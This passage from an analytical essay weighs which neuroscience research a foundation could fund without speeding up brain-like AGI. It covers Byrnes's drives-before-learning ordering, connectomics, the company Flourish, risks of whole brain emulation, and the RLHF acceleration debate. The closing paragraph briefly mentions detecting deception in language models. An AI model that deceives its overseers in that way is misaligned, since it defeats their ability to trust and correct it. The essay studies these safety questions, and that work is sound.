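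The foundation can deal with this by listing the kinds of knowledge a project would produce and estimating how much sooner people would have each kind than if the foundation refused the grant. On Byrnes's theory, the two kinds that matter most for AGI are knowledge of how the learning subsystem learns and knowledge of how the steering subsystem produces drives.

### Drives first, learning algorithms last

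Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially the circuits behind human social instincts, before they understand the cortex's learning algorithm, ideally a very long time before. He thinks people would start building superhuman AGI almost as soon as they understood the learning algorithms. If they understood those first, programmers would be experimenting with learners capable of AGI, and those who wanted to give them something like compassion would not know how. If they understood the social instincts first, people would understand compassion for some years before they could build AGI, which is much less dangerous.

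The ordering depends on his view that a brain-like AGI would get its motives from its reward function. It also assumes that developers would use knowledge about drives once they had it. A company in a hurry might not, so understanding social instincts early makes a kinder design possible but doesn't guarantee that developers will choose it.

Byrnes thinks neuroscience has the opposite priority. He says that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and study only the small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that feed directly into the learning algorithms. He wants to know how the brain calculates a reward signal, but they study how the signal changes the learner. A podcast interview published by The Transmitter (2025) gives him some independent support. In it, Ann Kennedy, who runs a theoretical neuroscience laboratory at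 the Scripps Research Institute, and her host discussed how open a field the theory of areas such as the hypothalamus still is, compared with the long history of theory about the cortex.

The cortex may also be easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain into types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but mostly repeat the same types, with modest local variations. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types, many of them rare and found only in one small area. Chen and Macosko compare these two regions to business software that handles tax rules, in which programmers have to write out each case. Swallowing, for example, needs a circuit that works dozens of muscles in the right order and checks breathing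 so that food doesn't enter the airway.

If they are right, someone who understands one patch of cortex understands a good deal about the rest, but researchers have to work through the hypothalamus circuit by circuit. Researchers would then probably understand the cortex first unless funders intervened. The cell counts are good evidence that the regions differ. The interpretation of the cortex as a learner and the hypothalamus as a reward function is weaker support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko took the idea from him and he helped them write the paper, which has not been peer reviewed.

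The two kinds of knowledge may not separate cleanly, though. In Byrnes's own sketch of compassion, circuits in the brainstem respond to what the cortex is thinking about. A full explanation of those circuits would have to include how they detect learned thoughts, and that might teach people something about the system that learns them.

### Counting the lead in years

The foundation can express the ordering as a number, the safety lead. This is the date when people understand the cortex's learning algorithm well enough to use it, minus the date when they understand human social drives well enough to write something similar into a reward function. A positive lead means that people understand the drives first.

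Suppose, with made-up dates, that people would understand the learning algorithm in 2040 and the drives in 2045 if the foundation did nothing. Grant A brings knowledge of the drives forward by four years and knowledge of the learning algorithm by one. Grant B brings knowledge of the drives forward by one year and knowledge of the learning algorithm by two.

| | Drives understood | Learning algorithm understood | Safety lead |
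|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 2045 | 2040 | −5 years |
| Grant A | 2041 | 2039 | −2 years |
| Grant B | 2044 | 2038 | −6 years |

Grant A adds three years to the lead and Grant B takes one year off it, even though both teams would learn something about drives and could truthfully say so in their applications. Even with Grant A, the learning algorithm still arrives first, so the foundation would need to fund more work of the same kind.

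Grant A also has a drawback that the lead does not measure. It brings the learning algorithm forward from 2040 to 2039, so everyone working on any other part of the safety problem loses a year. Byrnes has considered what else might change during a delay, such as world politics, computer security and the price of chips, and thinks those changes matter much less than the extra time for safety research. If the foundation weighs a lost year the same as a year of lead, Grant A scores 3 − 1 = 2 and Grant B scores −1 − 2 = −3.

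The estimates will be rough, but they should reflect how neglected each field is. Another laboratory studying the cortex may bring the answer only a few weeks sooner, while a new one studying social drives might be among only a handful and so make a larger difference.

### Byrnes's ratings

Byrnes rates eight research programmes on a five-star scale in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, which he revised in January 2026. The stars show how enthusiastic he is about each programme, and he doesn't adjust them for cost.

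He gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts, that is, finding out exactly which inputs the inborn circuits respond to, what they put out, and how this leads to moral feelings after a lifetime of learning. He distinguishes this from the question of how the brain's reinforcement learning works, which an experimenter can study with just one thing a rat likes and one it dislikes, such as cheese and electric shocks. He has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward, and practically none directly on what the reward function is.

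A reader asked Byrnes how to go about it, and whether it takes a doctorate in neuroscience. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, replied that he didn't know the best way. He suggested theorising, evaluating existing theories, going through existing data, and running new experiments, which he thought was a job for academic laboratories. One of his examples was a detailed wiring map of some small part of the hypothalamus, which might already exist in the literature.

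Byrnes gives reward function design four stars. He added it in the 2026 revision because reinforcement learning researchers have always been more interested in how to maximise a reward than in what the reward should be. Existing ideas include rewarding an agent for curiosity and inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. He would raise the rating to five for work aimed narrowly at alignment. This condition matters because a curiosity reward can help an agent learn faster without making it kinder.

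He gives three stars to checking his own neuroscience, which he calls the "Is Steve full of crap" programme. He thinks people should throw out the whole series if his claims about the brain are wrong. He takes off one star because he is confident that his claims are mostly right, though he admits he can't justify that confidence. He takes off another because many parts of the work come uncomfortably close to working out the details of the cortex's learning algorithm.

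A funder has no reason to share the first deduction, because a theory's author should not be the one to decide how much checking it needs. The second deduction is sound but applies only to some of the checks. For example, switching off cells in the hypothalamus to see whether an animal still cares for its young would test the theory but reveal almost nothing about how the cortex learns.

Byrnes gives minus five stars to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms. He wants people to make much more progress on whether and how they can use a brain-like AGI safely, long before anybody can build one.

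The other five programmes are in computer science or theory. Three of them get five stars: keeping an AGI's ideas sensible in unfamiliar situations, proving anything at all about what the entries in its world-model mean, and fitting all the pieces into one plan. A large, human-readable store of knowledge and an easy-to-use secure environment for testing young AGIs get three stars each.

### What a wiring map would reveal

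Byrnes applied the same reasoning to connectomics in a 2023 analysis, which he has since updated, and came out strongly in favour of it. He thinks a map of the connections between neurons would help people understand drives much more than learning, even though it sounds like exactly what someone would need to copy a brain.

His argument depends on where the wiring comes from. In his theory, learning produces most of the cortex's connections, so a map of an adult's cortex is like a list of the numbers inside a trained neural network. Someone with only that list might discover that the network can recognise cats, but would find it much harder to work out the procedure that adjusted the numbers during training, even though that procedure might be only a few lines of code. Evolution laid down much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map of which cells there detect a companion,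 and which cells they connect to, shows part of the program itself.

Byrnes also asked what further maps would add. Researchers had probably already published hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, and they had a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small, odd circuits that most researchers don't bother to measure unless a disease gives them a reason. They know a lot about the circuits for hunger, for example, because of obesity. Byrnes has read hundreds of papers that traced connections in these circuits by older methods, and says he would happily trade twenty brain-scanning papers for one of them.

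Chen and Macosko's review strengthens this part of his case. If the cortex repeats a few types of cell, researchers can learn most of what wiring can reveal about its general plan from a small sample, whereas the hypothalamus has no typical patch to sample.

The argument is weaker where researchers combine a map with other measurements. One reader who liked Byrnes's analysis suggested using connectomics to study how mice feel empathy, and pointed to work on the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. That dataset combines a wiring map of more than 500 million connections with activity recordings from more than 70,000 neurons. Unlike a map of one adult brain alone, this combination could help someone infer what the cortex computes. Comparing maps of animals before and after they learned a task might also show which connections changed and under what conditions, which is close to the learning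 rule itself.

Specialists are already trying to extract more information from maps of neural connections. Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* is a panel discussion on how to decode a memory from a static map. If specialists succeed, they will have recovered something the animal learned, as Byrnes's argument predicts, but the attempt could easily produce clues about how the brain stored it. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to help researchers build simulations and predictive models of neural circuits from connectomic data. These would help people understand both drives and learning, but nobody knows which they would help people understand more.

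### Whether the maps will arrive in time

In 2023 Byrnes had the vague impression that it was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer in the Princeton laboratory that led the first map of an adult fly's whole brain replied that he was wrong. The engineer's colleagues thought a whole mouse brain might take roughly a decade, and that even this was somewhat optimistic. The engineer said that imaging methods would not scale to larger brains without a breakthrough, and that the biggest bottleneck was correcting the software's tracing by hand. Byrnes answered that he had described a hope and not a forecast. He had in mind a technique from E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, that would give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software could match it from one slice of brain to the next.

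Researchers have made progress since then but are still far from mapping a primate brain. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and partners. It covers about 150,000 neurons and more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. One AI model smoothed over the gaps between blocks of tissue, and another traced each neuron through the tissue. In the 1970s, biologists started mapping a worm with just over 300 neurons. They gave up on computers after about two years and traced the cells by hand with coloured markers.

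Compared with a fly, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons and a human about a million times as many, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The hope for a whole primate brain by the end of the 2020s looks very unlikely to come true, with little more than three years left.

The foundation doesn't need a map of a whole human brain, though. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from chimpanzees', so human data would be best. The human hypothalamus is a few cubic centimetres, less than ten times the volume of a whole mouse brain. A team that could map a mouse brain could plausibly map a human hypothalamus next, though well-preserved human tissue is harder to get.

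A map also leaves out chemical signals that are especially important in the regions Byrnes wants to study. Many cells there communicate by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can act on distant cells that have no direct connection to the cell that released them. Chen and Macosko count dozens of these signalling systems, often starting in the steering subsystem. Byrnes would therefore like maps to show which cells make and receive each neuropeptide, though he accepts that any map would still need a lot of interpretation and follow-up experiments. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain its behaviour.

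### Mapping brains in the name of alignment

Marblestone and Payne make a similar argument in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal to the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains and publish everything. The brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is highly territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). They argue that AI laboratories could use these animals' reward circuits as a reference when designing motives for AI. The first full mouse map would be ready by the end of the second year, and the team would label the reward circuits in the third.

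Payne and Marblestone say that a mouse brain map once looked likely to cost a billion dollars or more and could soon cost nearer $30 million, thanks to new microscopes, barcodes and better tracing software. They know the technology well but have an interest in it, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. Their timetable would produce a mouse map in two years, whereas the Princeton engineer called a decade optimistic.

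The choice of animals makes the proposal much more useful for studying drives than five mouse maps would be. But with only one vole and two mice, researchers could not tell which of the many differences in wiring relate to forming pairs. A meadow vole, a close relative that does not form lasting pairs, would be a better comparison. Researchers would also have to test any candidate circuit in living animals, as Wu and colleagues did when they switched on parental care in mice. Even then, a circuit that keeps a vole with its mate might have little to do with sympathy for strangers.

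The proposal would speed up other things too, and Marblestone and Payne present this as an advantage. They promise a wiring template for energy-efficient computer chips, training for graduate students in "brain-inspired AI engineering", and a final workshop with American defence research agencies, partly to plan brain-inspired computing spin-offs. After five years the facility would open to outside users, who could choose what to map. On Byrnes's ordering, these effects count against the project, and someone who saw only the word "alignment" in the title would miss them.

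The team has to image the whole brain in any case, but a funder who likes the rest could ask it to trace the hypothalamus and brainstem first and leave the cortex for later. The funder could also ask it to spend more on neuropeptides and less on spin-offs. Changes like these would delay the medical benefits that depend on the cortex, which some people in Congress would care about more than AI.

Funders have less control over how cheaper tools are used. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes how Davi Bock's laboratory, which took 21 million images for the fruit fly map, is now trying to widen access to this technology. Bock wants to use it across biology. A funder of such tools cannot choose which part of the brain other scientists will study with them, and if most of those scientists already prefer the cortex, most of the new users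 will too.

### The opposite bet

Flourish, a company founded in 2025, is pursuing the kind of brain research that Byrnes hopes people will hold off on for now. It has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). One of its neuroscientists has described collecting data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The company is setting up a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, the small repeating units of the cortex. It uses connectomics and neuroscience to design AI architectures, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*.

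Flourish says it aims to cut AI's energy use, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it plans to put a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices. Byrnes thinks that kind of open-ended learning is what LLMs lack, so if Flourish achieved it by copying the cortex, it would be building the part of brain-like AGI that worries him most.

Flourish, a well-funded company, is now betting against Byrnes's claim that more maps of the cortex would add little. The investment doesn't show that he is wrong, because investors back many ideas that fail, and Flourish plans such a broad range of experiments that it might succeed with little help from its wiring data. Its interest in cortical columns also fits his argument, since a company looking for the learning algorithm has no obvious use for a map of the hypothalamus. The claim that connectomics mostly helps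 safety is therefore strongest for maps of the steering subsystem, and most doubtful for maps of cortical columns that come with recordings of their activity.

The foundation can work out how much doubt it can accept. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a mapping grant brings knowledge of drives forward by two years. There is a 20% chance that the same data also bring an understanding of the learning algorithm forward by five years, and otherwise they have no effect on it. The grant then widens the safety lead by 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 year on average, and it would stop widening the lead if the chance reached 40%. If the foundation also counts each year of lost time as being as bad as losing a year of lead, the average benefit is already zero at 20%. Limiting the grant to the hypothalamus and brainstem might cut the chance to 5%, which would raise the average benefit to 1.5 years, even after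 counting lost time.

Flourish's existence makes it more likely that someone will find a use for public data on the cortex. But if Flourish is going to map cortical columns anyway, a public map saves it less time, so the five years might shrink to one. The foundation would need to know how much of the foundation's data Flourish could easily produce for itself, which companies rarely disclose.

Flourish's timetable matters more than either effect. A programme like Marblestone and Payne's that began in January 2027 would label reward circuits in 2029 and finish at the end of 2031, while Flourish hopes for its breakthrough by the middle of 2031. Companies often miss their own deadlines, and a breakthrough in saving energy would not necessarily reveal the whole learning algorithm. If Flourish's breakthrough did reveal it, though, the lead in the earlier example would go from −5 years to −14,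 and neither grant would come close to making up the nine-year difference.

Byrnes estimates that safety research on designs other than LLMs gets well under 1% of the roughly $150 million spent on AGI safety each year, or less than $1.5 million. If Flourish spent its $500 million evenly over five years, it would spend more than sixty times as much each year. This comparison exaggerates the gap in knowledge, because medical funders also pay for some research on the hypothalamus. But they fund it to treat obesity and other diseases, and hardly any of them are looking for the circuits that make people care about one another.

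## Whole brain emulation: a safer goal with risky steps on the way

Byrnes wants people to understand human drives before they understand how the cortex learns, but research on the cortex gets much more money. Whole brain emulation might avoid this problem, because it would copy a person's drives along with their ability to learn. Nobody would have to write a reward function for compassion, or even understand how compassion works. But scientists would probably be able to copy useful parts of a brain long before they could copy a whole person.

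### Why a copied person looks safer

According to Daniel Eth, an emulation would start with the values of the person it copied, while programmers building AGI from the ground up would have to specify values such as fairness and happiness in a form the machine could use. He thinks small mistakes would matter less in an emulation, because brains tolerate small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists could use their existing methods to look for antisocial tendencies, and the laboratory could choose whom to copy.

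Eth also expects people to be able to stop a bad emulation, since there were already seven billion beings with human-level intelligence and none had taken over the world. He thinks the brain's messy structure would probably slow an emulation's attempts to make itself more intelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom finds it less clear why emulation should lead to a slower rise, but suggests that emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI and might outdo humans only in speed and numbers.

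Estimates of that speed differ widely. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks emulations might generally run about 1,000 times faster than people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts the limit at about five times human speed. It estimates that one emulation would need around 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. If the memo is right, a bad emulation would be fairly easy to contain, but a good one couldn't do much more than the person it copied.

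### Risks that remain after success

An emulated person could edit their own mind. Eth accepts that every change would risk altering the person's values, but expects emulations to avoid becoming people they would not want to be. That protection only works if the emulation controls the changes. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a world of emulated workers, predicts that market forces would favour the most profitable ones. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, describes how an owner could go further by changing what the emulation finds pleasant so that it concentrates on its work, connecting it to other software, and removing whatever gets in the way. After enough such changes, knowing that the program began as a decent person would tell us little about what it would do.

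Even an unaltered emulation could be dangerous if it gained great power. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* points out that digital people would not age or die, so they could keep one set of values in force for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. The careers advice organisation is not sure that speeding up emulation would be good overall.

Bostrom raises a further problem, which he calls the second transition. AI would ultimately be more powerful than emulations, so a world that had safely developed emulations would still face the transition to AI later. Going straight to AI would mean facing one dangerous transition instead of two.

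Eth answers that emulations would make the later transition safer, citing Hanson's prediction that they would be more patient than most people today, make fewer mistakes, and prepare better for disasters. But Hanson also predicts fierce economic competition, which could push firms to skip safety work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developing AI without emulations has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe, and developing emulations has a 5% chance. Developing emulations first is then safer only if they cut the risk from AI to below about 21%. That improvement is modest, so the second transition is not a decisive objection if emulations do arrive first and stay human.

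### What has to be copied

An emulation requires a scan of one particular brain and a set of rules for how its neurons respond and change. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work into recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and modelling it on a computer. It says that recording every cell in a living human brain will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons. It therefore proposes starting with small animals, learning rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and applying those rules to larger brains.

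Scientists know a lot about how neurons respond within milliseconds, but much less about how the connections between them strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over hours and days, which is how people learn. According to the 2026 memo, most demonstrations and most estimates, including those in the 2025 report, leave out these slower changes. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal, BAAIWorm, makes a simulated worm move in basic ways but cannot learn. A human emulation that left out these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, then fail to form a memory of what had just happened.

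If an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, it might resemble the original person after years on a drug. The memo notes that antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory, and sleep loss disrupts learning. It warns that uploading someone could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". One researcher thinks scientists have no agreed standard for what counts as a good enough emulation, according to MIT's McGovern Institute for brain research.

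So the safety of an emulation depends on getting the learning rules almost exactly right. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to leave those rules until last, and a programmer could use a rough version of them in an AI that has no human drives.

### Bostrom's technology coupling

Bostrom calls it technology coupling when speeding up one technology tends to lead to another. He warns that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, a looser imitation of the brain that he ranks as the least safe of three routes to AGI. He therefore thinks that a supporter of emulation might still do better not to promote it.

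Eth describes a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, its expected safety first falls because it becomes messier and harder to give chosen values. Safety rises only once the copy is close enough to a human brain to include human values.

A funder can't judge emulation research by its goal alone, because a project that stops halfway may do good or harm depending on whether brain-like AGI is safer than the alternatives.

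### Eth's case for neural probes

Eth looks for research that would help emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AGI, and proposes nanoscale neural probes. These devices, which nobody had built when he wrote, would be small enough to record activity inside living neurons and at the junctions between them. He doubts that emulation is possible without them, because electron microscopes destroy the tissue they examine, brain scanners such as MRI can't capture such small details, and methods that record single cells can't follow large circuits.

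A designer of neuromorphic AGI needs these details less, because someone who had found the general principles in some other way could fill any remaining gaps with algorithms that work differently from the brain's. The probes would therefore remove an obstacle that mostly slows emulation.

Eth concedes that the probes would also help neuromorphic AGI overtake AGI built from the ground up. He thinks this matters less than helping emulation overtake neuromorphic AGI, because those two are similar and would probably arrive close together, so a few years could easily change their order. Suppose that without probes neuromorphic AGI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2063, and that probes bring neuromorphic AGI forward by four years and emulation by eight. Emulation then arrives in 2055, a year before neuromorphic AGI. AGI built from the ground up would still come first if it was due in 2045,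 but if it was due in 2080, the probes would put emulation first.

The argument fails if emulation is far behind. If emulation were due in 2080, the same probes would bring it forward only to 2072, and neuromorphic AGI would still come first, four years sooner. Eth's only evidence that the two would arrive close together is their similarity. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom disagree with him that probes are needed. In 2008 they proposed that researchers could combine scans of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons.

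The probes also have a drawback under Byrnes's ordering. They would let scientists watch connections change while an animal learns, which no map of a dead brain can show. This would help emulation, as Eth says, but it would also be some of the most useful data for a company trying to copy the cortex's learning algorithm.

### Partial copies come first

Some critics now go further than Bostrom and argue that emulation research does harm by default. They agree that a true emulation could be very valuable, since an emulated person might carefully increase their own intelligence and then help prevent a catastrophe. But they object to everything researchers would produce before achieving one.

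Progress would be uneven because some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others. Fast electrical signals are easier to record than slow chemical changes, and areas near the surface are easier to reach than deep ones. Researchers would therefore have only partial emulations for years. A partial emulation could be as limited as an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron, with no ability to speak or think.

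AI developers would then adopt whatever was useful. They have the staff, computers and experience to turn a promising mechanism into a working system, and they don't need the system to be human. A laboratory trying to complete an emulation might do something similar by using machine learning to fill in the mechanisms it could not measure. It is much easier to train a system to perform well than to make it work internally as a person does. The result might act like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, and each round of training might make it more capable and less human.

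On this view, the harm continues until the emulation is nearly complete, because only a complete emulation brings human values. The critics suggest, roughly, that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

Some advocates of emulation want AI to benefit from their work. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article released with the 2025 report, Max Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying the brain's "computational solutions" so they can be used elsewhere.

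The historical evidence for the critics' view is weaker. They admit that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, which they explain by saying that neuroscience is still at an early stage. The 2026 memo estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that a $100 million grant for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2% of a year, so the grant would speed up AI by less than a day.

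The memo reaches this figure by treating emulation research as average neuroscience, which it may not be. It also considers a 20% chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery will bring AI forward by five years, which averages to one year per decade. If a project to work out the brain's learning rules supplied half of that chance, it would speed up AI by an average of six months per decade. That share is plausible, since the memo says almost nobody is working on those rules. The memo's figure also comes from an appendix, and the memo says that the AI system Claude wrote most of the appendices and that they are less polished than the rest. The figure is reasonable for scanning equipment, but a funder should not rely on it for a project aimed at learning.

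### Exceptions and replies

The critics concede that AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to use than the critics fear. A frozen emulation that copies only electrical activity might also be easy to make and useful, but the critics doubt this because an emulated person who lasts one minute may be no more useful than a modern LLM. They also allow that some connectomics might help on balance, if it does not investigate the learning algorithm.

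Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at true human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge along the way. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess that it was harmful, but he would want to ask what the work involved. He cares less about whether a result counts as a partial emulation than about what people could learn from it. He worries much less about copying what an animal already knows than about copying how it works out something new.

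He also thinks people are unlikely to copy a brain without understanding it. He says even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time, whereas a programmer who understands the game can write it in a few lines. If he is right, a successful emulation project would have to work out the logic of learning, which strengthens the critics' case against such a project. Raw scans would also be less dangerous than the critics suppose.

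The main disagreement is about how much risk is worth taking for progress on safety. Byrnes says funders should give "high but not infinite" weight to the harm of speeding up AGI and judge each argument on its merits. One critic replies that many people have made such arguments for AI safety research and been wrong, and that although some of the arguments are probably good, grantmakers have not been able to tell which. This is a good reason to demand more evidence, but treating it as decisive would rule out funding any research that might also speed up AGI.

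Another reader defended emulation because researchers can check their progress. They could start with a fly, then a mouse, then a small monkey, and compare each emulation's behaviour with the real animal's. The reader also argued that an emulated mouse would not take over the world. The critic agreed, but worried that an AI company could enlarge the emulated cortex many times and train it on useful tasks. Comparing emulations with real animals makes them more accurate, but does not prevent this.

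### Could a sealed project avoid the harm?

A government or foundation might try to complete the project in secret and publish nothing until it had a working emulation of a person. This would keep partial results from AI companies. The critics think such secrecy is implausible, because staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and even the news that something can be done helps others do it.

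The project's size would make it harder to keep secret. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, most of them specially built, and 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak. The team would also have to practise on animals, because scanning destroys the brain and a missed chemical marker would ruin the result.

If each worker had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of revealing something important, a project with 2,000 people would have only about a 14% chance of leaking nothing in ten years. If just 200 of them knew anything important about learning, that chance would be about 82%. Sealing off that small group is more realistic than hiding the whole project, but the group would still have to solve one of the hardest problems in neuroscience with little outside help.

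The critics don't think that copying a brain without trying to understand it, so that there is no theory to leak, would work in practice. Researchers would need partial models to find out whether their scans had captured the right details, and the methods for copying a whole brain would also work on a small piece of cortex. Byrnes's *Pong* example suggests that a copy without shortcuts might also be far too slow to run.

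### How likely does success have to be?

A funder can compare the value of a true emulation with the harm from an incomplete one. Suppose full success is worth +100 and a partial result −10. The project then has positive expected value if its chance of full success is above about 9%, where 0.09 × 100 roughly equals 0.91 × 10. If a partial result is worth −50, the chance must be above about 33%.

These figures assume that a successful project causes none of the harm. If the critics are right, even a successful project would produce partial emulations that AI developers could use before the project was finished.

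| Harm from partial emulations | Chance of success needed if only an incomplete project does harm | Chance needed if every project does harm on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 33% | 50% |

Many projects would produce nothing useful and do neither good nor harm. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of full success, worth 100, an 18% chance of a partial result, and an 80% chance of producing nothing useful. If a partial result does 10 units of harm, the project scores 2 − 1.8 = +0.2. If it does 50, the project scores 2 − 9 = −7. For a given level of harm, the score depends on how likely full success is compared with a partial result. A very difficult project can therefore be nearly harmless if it usually fails before producing a partial result, but it becomes more harmful if it tends to fail later.

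Whether a partial result scores as positive or negative also depends on whether brain-like AGI is safe. A funder who concluded that it would be safer than the LLM-based alternative might score a partial result at +5, and the project would then have positive expected value however small its chance of success. On Byrnes's view, the score is negative, probably by a large amount.

### If AGI arrives first

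This calculation should use the chance that a true emulation arrives in time to matter. Schons guesses that a convincing emulation of a mouse brain might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He makes the human estimate conditional on earlier success with smaller brains, and says human emulation could be 20 to 50 years away. The 2026 memo notes that he seems to mean a generic brain that can't learn, whereas the safety argument requires emulating a particular person who can. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

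If the chance of emulation arriving first is 2%, the project is worthwhile only if the harm from a partial result is below about 2, on a scale where success is worth +100. The EA Forum post *Digital people could make AI safer* also accepts that AI will probably come first, but expresses the hope that the research would help earlier by improving connections between brains and computers. A funder who shares this hope could fund work on those connections directly, without trying to emulate a whole person.

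Byrnes has hoped that complete connectomes would let emulation arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI. If a map of a human brain already existed when somebody worked out how the cortex learns, people could use the discovery to finish an emulation as well as to build an AGI. But the map would have to be ready years in advance, and according to the memo, it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before AGI arrives. The memo's estimate is that even with help from a superintelligence, emulation would take at least six months from scratch and could easily take more than a year, partly because lab-grown neurons for experiments need one to three months to mature and the team would have to test the method on mice before scanning a person.

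Even the critics see one situation in which racing to finish an emulation might make sense. If Flourish or another company had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but not yet built an AGI with them, an emulation project would have little dangerous knowledge left to reveal. A funder might therefore want a plan for finishing an emulation quickly, without now funding the research on learning that would bring that situation about.

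Emulation might also matter if countries agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. One reader thought emulation would then be the safest thing to fund. The critic replied that emulation research is itself AGI research, and would make a pause harder to maintain by spreading new algorithms. The memo gives about a 1% chance that emulations would prove useful and the world would also agree to a pause. It estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by about a third of a month and lower the chance of an existential disaster by about three in a million.

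The memo treats the possibility that the same money might speed up AI by a day as negligible. But if an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, losing a day would raise that chance by about 27 in a million, nine times the grant's benefit. The grant does more good than harm only if an extra year would lower the chance of disaster by less than about a tenth of a percentage point, and anyone who believes that has little reason to worry about the order in which technologies arrive.

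## Doing the safety research in time and without speeding up brain-like AGI

Research into whether brain-like AGI is safe could bring it closer, just as emulation research could. Even an evaluation that reveals nothing useful for building AGI can fail, because developers may ignore its findings or finish building AGI before the evaluation is done.

### The dispute over training on human ratings

AI safety researchers have already argued over whether their own work sped up AI. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an LLM on human ratings. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he expected more ambitious safety methods to need the same components. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 intensified competition among the big technology companies.

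Two months later, Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by reasoning about it, and that someone was bound to develop RLHF eventually. He made a "wild" guess that he had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which fits his other guess that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

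A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that an earlier OpenAI model, trained on examples of good answers, was only modestly worse. He thought people were amazed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to talk to and they hadn't noticed how good LLMs had become, which the release of GPT-4 would have shown them anyway. He added that if people credited every such decision with so large an effect, the total would far exceed all the growth in AI investment.

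The two of them disagreed mostly about what other people would have done, which nobody can test. RLHF became a standard part of training LLMs and gave safety researchers something to study, such as how systems over-optimise learned rewards. The argument against his work that Christiano found most compelling was that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well with GPT-3. If researchers couldn't yet use their early start, it did less to make up for the days they lost.

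A reward function for brain-like AGI could have a similar commercial effect. Suppose a laboratory finds one that makes small agents pleasant to deal with, but can't yet say whether they would stay that way if they became much more capable. Companies would then have a product to sell and a stronger reason to pay for better learning algorithms. The danger is small while nobody has a learner worth selling, and it grows as companies get closer to one. A funder should therefore ask whether a project removes an obstacle that keeps companies away, as well as whether it reveals how the cortex learns. Christiano's rule is also useful here. He wants researchers to justify each project by the important failure it would help prevent, and doesn't count work as good just because it improves RLHF.

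### What to publish and whom to tell

Researchers also disagreed in 2023 about whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, speeds up AI capabilities. Anthropic's work on induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, had motivated at least two papers on making AI more capable. Researchers who looked for other examples found hardly any, which reassured some people. Others replied that the field still understood too little to help anyone, and that it would probably start to help safety researchers and developers at the same time. One contributor thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding an LLM well enough to write one by hand, and expected such knowledge to lead to much more capable AI.

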